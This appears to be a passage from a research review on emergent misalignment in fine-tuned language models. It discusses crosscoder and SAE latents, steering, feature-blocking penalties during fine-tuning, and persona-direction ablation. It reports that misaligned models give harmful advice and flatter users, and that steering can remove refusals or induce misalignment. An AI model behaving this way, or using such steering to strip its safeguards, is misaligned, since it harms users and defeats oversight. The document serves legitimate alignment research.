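If a direction has strength 2.0 in the original chat model and 2.3 in the fine-tuned copy, a latent that reconstructs it as 2.15 in both leaves a total squared error of only $0.15^2+0.15^2=0.045$, so ordinary training barely penalizes the latent for missing the change. The delta loss separately penalizes the missing difference of 0.3. Its weight in the full objective is only 0.005, because larger values made the reconstructions worse.

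The training text also helps reveal differences between the two models. The original model answered 100,000 ordinary prompts and the fine-tuned model answered another 100,000. Both models then processed all of this text, which made up about a tenth of the 200 million training tokens. Generating it doesn't require knowing what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers also included the fine-tuning data by default, but leaving it out gave much the same latents.

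Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten fine-tuned models with known quirks, such as a false belief about baking or a secret word. Six were emergently misaligned copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, each trained on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or advice about extreme sports. For each model, they examined the three non-shared latents with the highest relative decoder norms, and in all ten cases they found one that controlled the trained behaviour. With ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders, they found such a latent in the misaligned Qwen models but not in the misaligned Llama models.

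### The misalignment latent and the refusal latent

In the misaligned models, two latents stood out. The first is most active on manipulation, sexual role-play, cryptocurrency speculation and other risky financial advice. Adding it to the fine-tuned models made them more misaligned, and subtracting it made them less so. Adding it also made the original models misaligned, although they had not received the harmful training. This effect was stronger than the improvement from subtracting it from the fine-tuned models, much as with the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o.

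The steered answers only partly matched the training topic. Steering with the latent from the financial models produced suggestions of speculative investments in unrelated conversations, but steering with the one from the medical models often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. This is hard to explain if the latent represents only the narrow behavior taught in training.

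The second latent is most active on harmful requests that the model refuses. Adding it made both the original and the fine-tuned models refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting it made them comply with harmful ones. The refusal test used only nine harmful prompts and four harmless ones, but the result agrees with Vetter and colleagues' finding that misaligned models have weakened refusal features.

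Kassem and colleagues compared the misalignment latent with persona directions in the Qwen model trained on financial advice to see whether it matched a known persona. Its cosine similarity was 0.171 with a toxic persona and 0.175 with a refusal persona, the highest of any latent in the dictionary. The best match among 17,920 random directions in a space of this size would be roughly 0.07, so the similarity is probably not due to chance. But it is low, and a latent for a toxic character should not resemble a refusing one equally. The two persona directions may simply have harmful subject matter in common.

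The researchers suggest that the latent combines several kinds of misbehaviour, which would lower its similarity to any one persona. A larger dictionary of about 114,000 latents supports this, because it has about six related latents in place of the single one, each linked to a different harmful behaviour.

### Why a non-shared latent can steer the original model

The misalignment latent works in the original model as well as the fine-tuned one, even though it is "non-shared". That label describes the latent's place in the dictionary, which the researchers assign before training, and doesn't imply that the original model lacks the concept. Every non-shared latent has a decoder vector for each model, and nothing forces the original model's vector to zero.

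The lengths of these vectors suggest that the original model's part is substantial. In the runs without fine-tuning data, the most extreme relative norm was 52.5, presumably a percentage. The longer vector would then be only about 11% longer than the shorter one, and the latent would count as shared by the cut-offs that Minder and colleagues used. The score does stand out from chance, though, because all the non-shared latents scored between 49.2 and 50.6 when Kassem and colleagues trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama.

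The two vectors differ more in direction than in length, with cosine similarities centred near 0.2 across the dictionary. A latent can therefore contribute something different to each model, like the poorly aligned shared features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The relative norm does not measure this difference.

In steering, the researcher supplies the direction, so the original model only has to respond to it in its later layers, which brief fine-tuning hardly changes. The steering results support Kassem and colleagues' conclusion that the original model has a capability that is normally inactive, but they don't show that the model ever produces the direction by itself. Latent Scaling could measure how much of the direction is present in the original model's activations on the same text.

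A latent that misaligns both models would probably also fail Jiralerspong and Bricken's steering test for exclusivity. So the best candidate for the cause of misalignment was a direction that the original model could already act on, even though it was found with a method designed to detect fine-tuning-specific features. This favours the persona explanation, although the latent's content looks as much like harmful material in general as like a character.

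### Blocking features during fine-tuning

Steering shows that a feature can produce misalignment. To test whether misalignment from fine-tuning depends on that feature, researchers can prevent the feature from changing during training and see whether the model still becomes misaligned. *BLOCK-EM* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B.

The researchers first fine-tuned a copy of the model on incorrect financial advice, then used an SAE at layer 20 of 32 to find the 250 latents whose activation rose most and the 250 whose activation fell most. They steered both models with each latent to find those that could both misalign the original and repair the misaligned copy. After adjusting the steering strengths to limit incoherence, they selected 20 latents.

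Next they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty on those latents. Let $K^+$ be the selected latents that had risen and $K^-$ those that had fallen. For each token of the training answers, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}=\sum_{k\in K^+}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{tuned}}-f_k^{\text{orig}}\big)^2+\sum_{k\in K^-}\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f_k^{\text{orig}}-f_k^{\text{tuned}}\big)^2,$$

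averaged over tokens, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ and added to the usual training loss. If a latent in $K^+$ has strength 2.0 in the original model, raising it to 2.5 costs 0.25 and lowering it to 1.5 costs nothing. The model is therefore free to change in any way except the one associated with misalignment.

On 29 test prompts not used to select the latents, ordinary fine-tuning produced 40% misaligned answers. A penalty weight of 1,000 reduced this to 21% with almost no extra incoherence. A weight of 100,000 reduced it to 2.8%, but 12% of the answers were then incoherent. Training only the layers up to the penalised one worked better. Misalignment fell from 38% to 3%, and incoherence stayed near its usual level.

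The same 20 latents also worked for other training data. Across six fields, including law, health and insecure code, a weight of 13,000 reduced misalignment by 93% on average and raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points. Performance on the trained task, which was to give bad advice or write vulnerable code, fell by about 4% in relative terms. The models therefore still learned the narrow misbehaviour but mostly stopped applying it elsewhere. Learning to give bad advice evidently doesn't require these features to change.

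The choice of latents matters. Penalising 20 random latents didn't reduce misalignment, and penalising the 20 whose activity changed most helped only partly. This fits the weak link between how much a feature changes and its effect. (In the models that Vetter and colleagues studied, only 7% to 27% of features changed.) A KL-divergence penalty for departing from the original model's output also gave a worse trade-off between misalignment and the trained task.

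Penalising only the latents that rose, or only those that fell, was less effective than penalising both, as we would expect if misaligned models both gain harmful traits and lose part of the Assistant persona. But each half also contains fewer latents, and the number penalised matters by itself. Misalignment dropped sharply once the penalised set reached about 13 latents. Penalising only the last three added before that drop had little effect, so no single latent seems to be responsible.

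The experiment also provides more direct evidence about causes than about personas. Ustaomeroglu and Qu chose latents based on the effects of steering them and did not require them to represent a character. Some may concern tone or genre, as several of GPT-4o's misalignment latents do.

### Misalignment returns under longer training

All these results come from a single pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. One model trained for two passes with a penalty weight of 3,000 gave misaligned answers about 32% of the time. The penalty stayed near zero throughout, so training had not overridden it.

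A change in the latents' meaning during the longer training is unlikely to be the main reason misalignment returned, since the SAE still reconstructed the activations well. Misalignment also returned when the researchers froze the layers after the penalised one, so it didn't depend on those layers learning to produce it by themselves. When they replaced the layer-20 activation of each newly generated token with the original model's, misalignment fell to 0%, with no incoherence and 2% refusals. The signal must therefore have passed through layer 20, apparently along directions that the penalty didn't cover.

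A new search of this model found other latents at layer 20 that could still cause or repair misalignment. Their average effect was about 60% of the original set's. Expanding the penalised set to 100 with such latents kept misalignment lower during long training but didn't eliminate it.

The 20 latents are therefore not strictly necessary for emergent misalignment. Training seems to act through them first, but with enough training the model becomes misaligned through other latents. This is evidence against any account in which a few particular features are the only cause. It is weaker evidence against the broader persona explanation, because the replacement latents may represent the same sort of character in other ways. Reading the text that activates the replacements would help to decide this. If they respond to villains and manipulators, the persona is still involved, but if they respond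 to something unrelated, broad misalignment doesn't need a persona.

The evidence that the original latents stayed suppressed is also incomplete, because the penalty covers only the training answers and the misalignment appears on other questions. The latents could stay low when the model gives financial advice but rise when someone asks what it would do as ruler of the world, and the penalty would still be near zero. In that case, the latents might still be necessary for the misalignment.

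### Removing a direction and steering away from it

A stronger intervention prevents the model from using a whole set of persona directions during training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracted these directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same replies after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. Because the replies were identical, the difference in activations reflected the speaker each prompt described.

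Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing an equal number of random directions left the rate at 27.5%. But the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was meant to learn, and its score on that narrow task fell from 0.902 to zero. Perhaps a model can't learn to be a reckless adviser if it can't represent a reckless speaker. The two measurements aren't independent, though, because both rely on the same alignment ratings, and anything that improves all the answers will lower the score for bad advice. BLOCK-EM's more selective penalty is better evidence that the narrow and broad behaviours can be separated.

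Removing the directions after fine-tuning, rather than during it, reduced misalignment by only 36%. The directions may be needed more for learning the behaviour than for producing it later, or removing them during generation may be too weak to stop it.

In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found that removing a persona direction from a misaligned Qwen2.5 model reduced its misalignment from 21% to 10%. But when they steered a model away from the direction while training it on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%. The result held in three training runs, and steering along random directions didn't cause an increase.

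The likely reason is that training compensates for the steering. If a researcher subtracts 2 units of a direction that helps to fit the data, the model can learn to add 2 units back. Once the steering stops, the extra 2 units remain. BLOCK-EM avoids this because its penalty applies only once a latent moves past its original level. The effect of a persona feature therefore depends on how researchers intervene, and failing to suppress a behavior this way doesn't show that the feature was irrelevant.

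### Selecting latents by their contribution to a bad reply

The search in GPT-4o, like BLOCK-EM's, began with the latents whose activity changed most. Such a search can miss a latent that changed little but strongly affects the answers. Dupré la Tour and Mossing tried to select latents by their effect from the start, using a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of replies, and each pair had one misaligned and one aligned reply to the same prompt.

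The ideal test would set each latent's direction to its average level and measure how much less likely the bad reply became. With about two million latents, this would take far too much computation, so they used an approximation called attribution. For a token of the prompt with activation $\mathbf{h}$, the attribution of latent $j$ is

$$\delta_j=-(\mathbf{g}\cdot\mathbf{d}_j)\,\big((\mathbf{h}-\bar{\mathbf{h}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_j\big),$$

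where $\bar{\mathbf{h}}$ is the average activation over many prompts and $\mathbf{g}$ is the gradient, which gives the effect of small changes in the activation on the reply's cross-entropy loss. One calculation of the gradient serves all the latents.

Suppose the activation has a component of 5 along a latent's direction, compared with an average of 1, and each extra unit lowers the bad reply's loss by 0.02. The attribution is $0.02\times4=0.08$, the estimated rise in loss if the component returned to its average. If each unit raises the aligned reply's loss by 0.01, the attribution for that reply is $-0.04$. The difference, 0.12, measures how much the latent shifts the model towards the bad reply over the aligned one. Dupré la Tour and Mossing averaged this difference over tokens and pairs, then kept the 100 highest-scoring latents. The approximation is accurate only where the gradient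 stays fairly constant between the actual and average levels.

A latent that could cause misalignment gets an attribution score of zero if it is at its average level. Attribution therefore estimates which active latents made a bad reply more likely, while steering tests which latents could produce one. Attribution doesn't explain why the model gave the bad reply on one occasion and the good reply on another, because the prompt's activations are the same in both cases and the choice between the replies is random.

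The words closest to the top latents include "outrage", "murdering", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan". The researchers steered with these 100 latents, chosen by attribution, and with the 100 whose activity had changed most. The attribution set contained more latents that could cause or suppress misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The researchers expect this advantage to grow after broader fine-tuning, where many changes are unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

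Both methods found individual latents that can strongly control misalignment, many of which concern hostile or immoral content, but they ranked different latents first. The top latent by attribution was the "provocative" one, which also had the strongest steering effect in either set.

The same latent ranked first in the case about endorsing users' beliefs, which used 148 pairs of replies. Adding it to another model raised this behaviour by 40 percentage points. One character would not obviously both flatter users and threaten humanity, so the result fits an explanation based on extreme, emotional rhetoric at least as well as one based on a villain. A persona may be only one of several kinds of feature that lead to misalignment.

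Attribution uses only one model, so a high score doesn't show whether fine-tuning created the latent, strengthened it or left it unchanged. Researchers still need to compare models to find that out.

### Whether the cause was present before fine-tuning

The Qwen2.5-14B experiment gives fairly direct evidence that the original model could already be misaligned in this way. Adding the persona directions to the model, with no harmful training, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while at least 98% stayed coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers. But the directions came from a chat model, so post-training could have formed them.

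Drake and Eberstadt transplanted a persona direction from one model into another that shared only its pre-training. Misaligned answers rose to 2.8%, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The effect is small, but the second model's ability to respond to the direction probably came from pre-training.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a model's activations before harmful fine-tuning also predict which questions it will answer badly afterward. They used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained on risky financial advice or insecure code. They measured the original model's activation on each test question along 150 random directions, then fitted a linear model to predict from these measurements how harmless the fine-tuned model's answers would be.

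The predictions explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores when based on the original chat model's activations, and 27% to 48% when based on its base model's, so much of what makes a question vulnerable is already detectable before post-training. With shuffled scores, they explained none of the variation. In the best case, the typical error fell from 24 to 16 points on a 100-point scale.

This doesn't show that a persona is the cause. Random directions preserve a lot of information about a question's topic, and some topics offer more opportunities for a harmful answer than others. Activations from an unrelated model might predict the scores just as well. The persona explanation would have stronger support if activity in known persona features predicted the scores better than topic alone.

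Zhang and colleagues also found that fine-tuning changed a test question's activations more predictably when the question's representation before fine-tuning overlapped more with those of the training prompts. At layer 32 of 64, this overlap explained about 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' changes could reconstruct the test question's change, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The model's representations before fine-tuning thus influence where a harmful lesson spreads, which agrees with the finding by Li, Dai and colleagues that misalignment is strongest near the training data. These representations don't determine the result alone, because the same original model develops different patterns of misalignment after training on different datasets.
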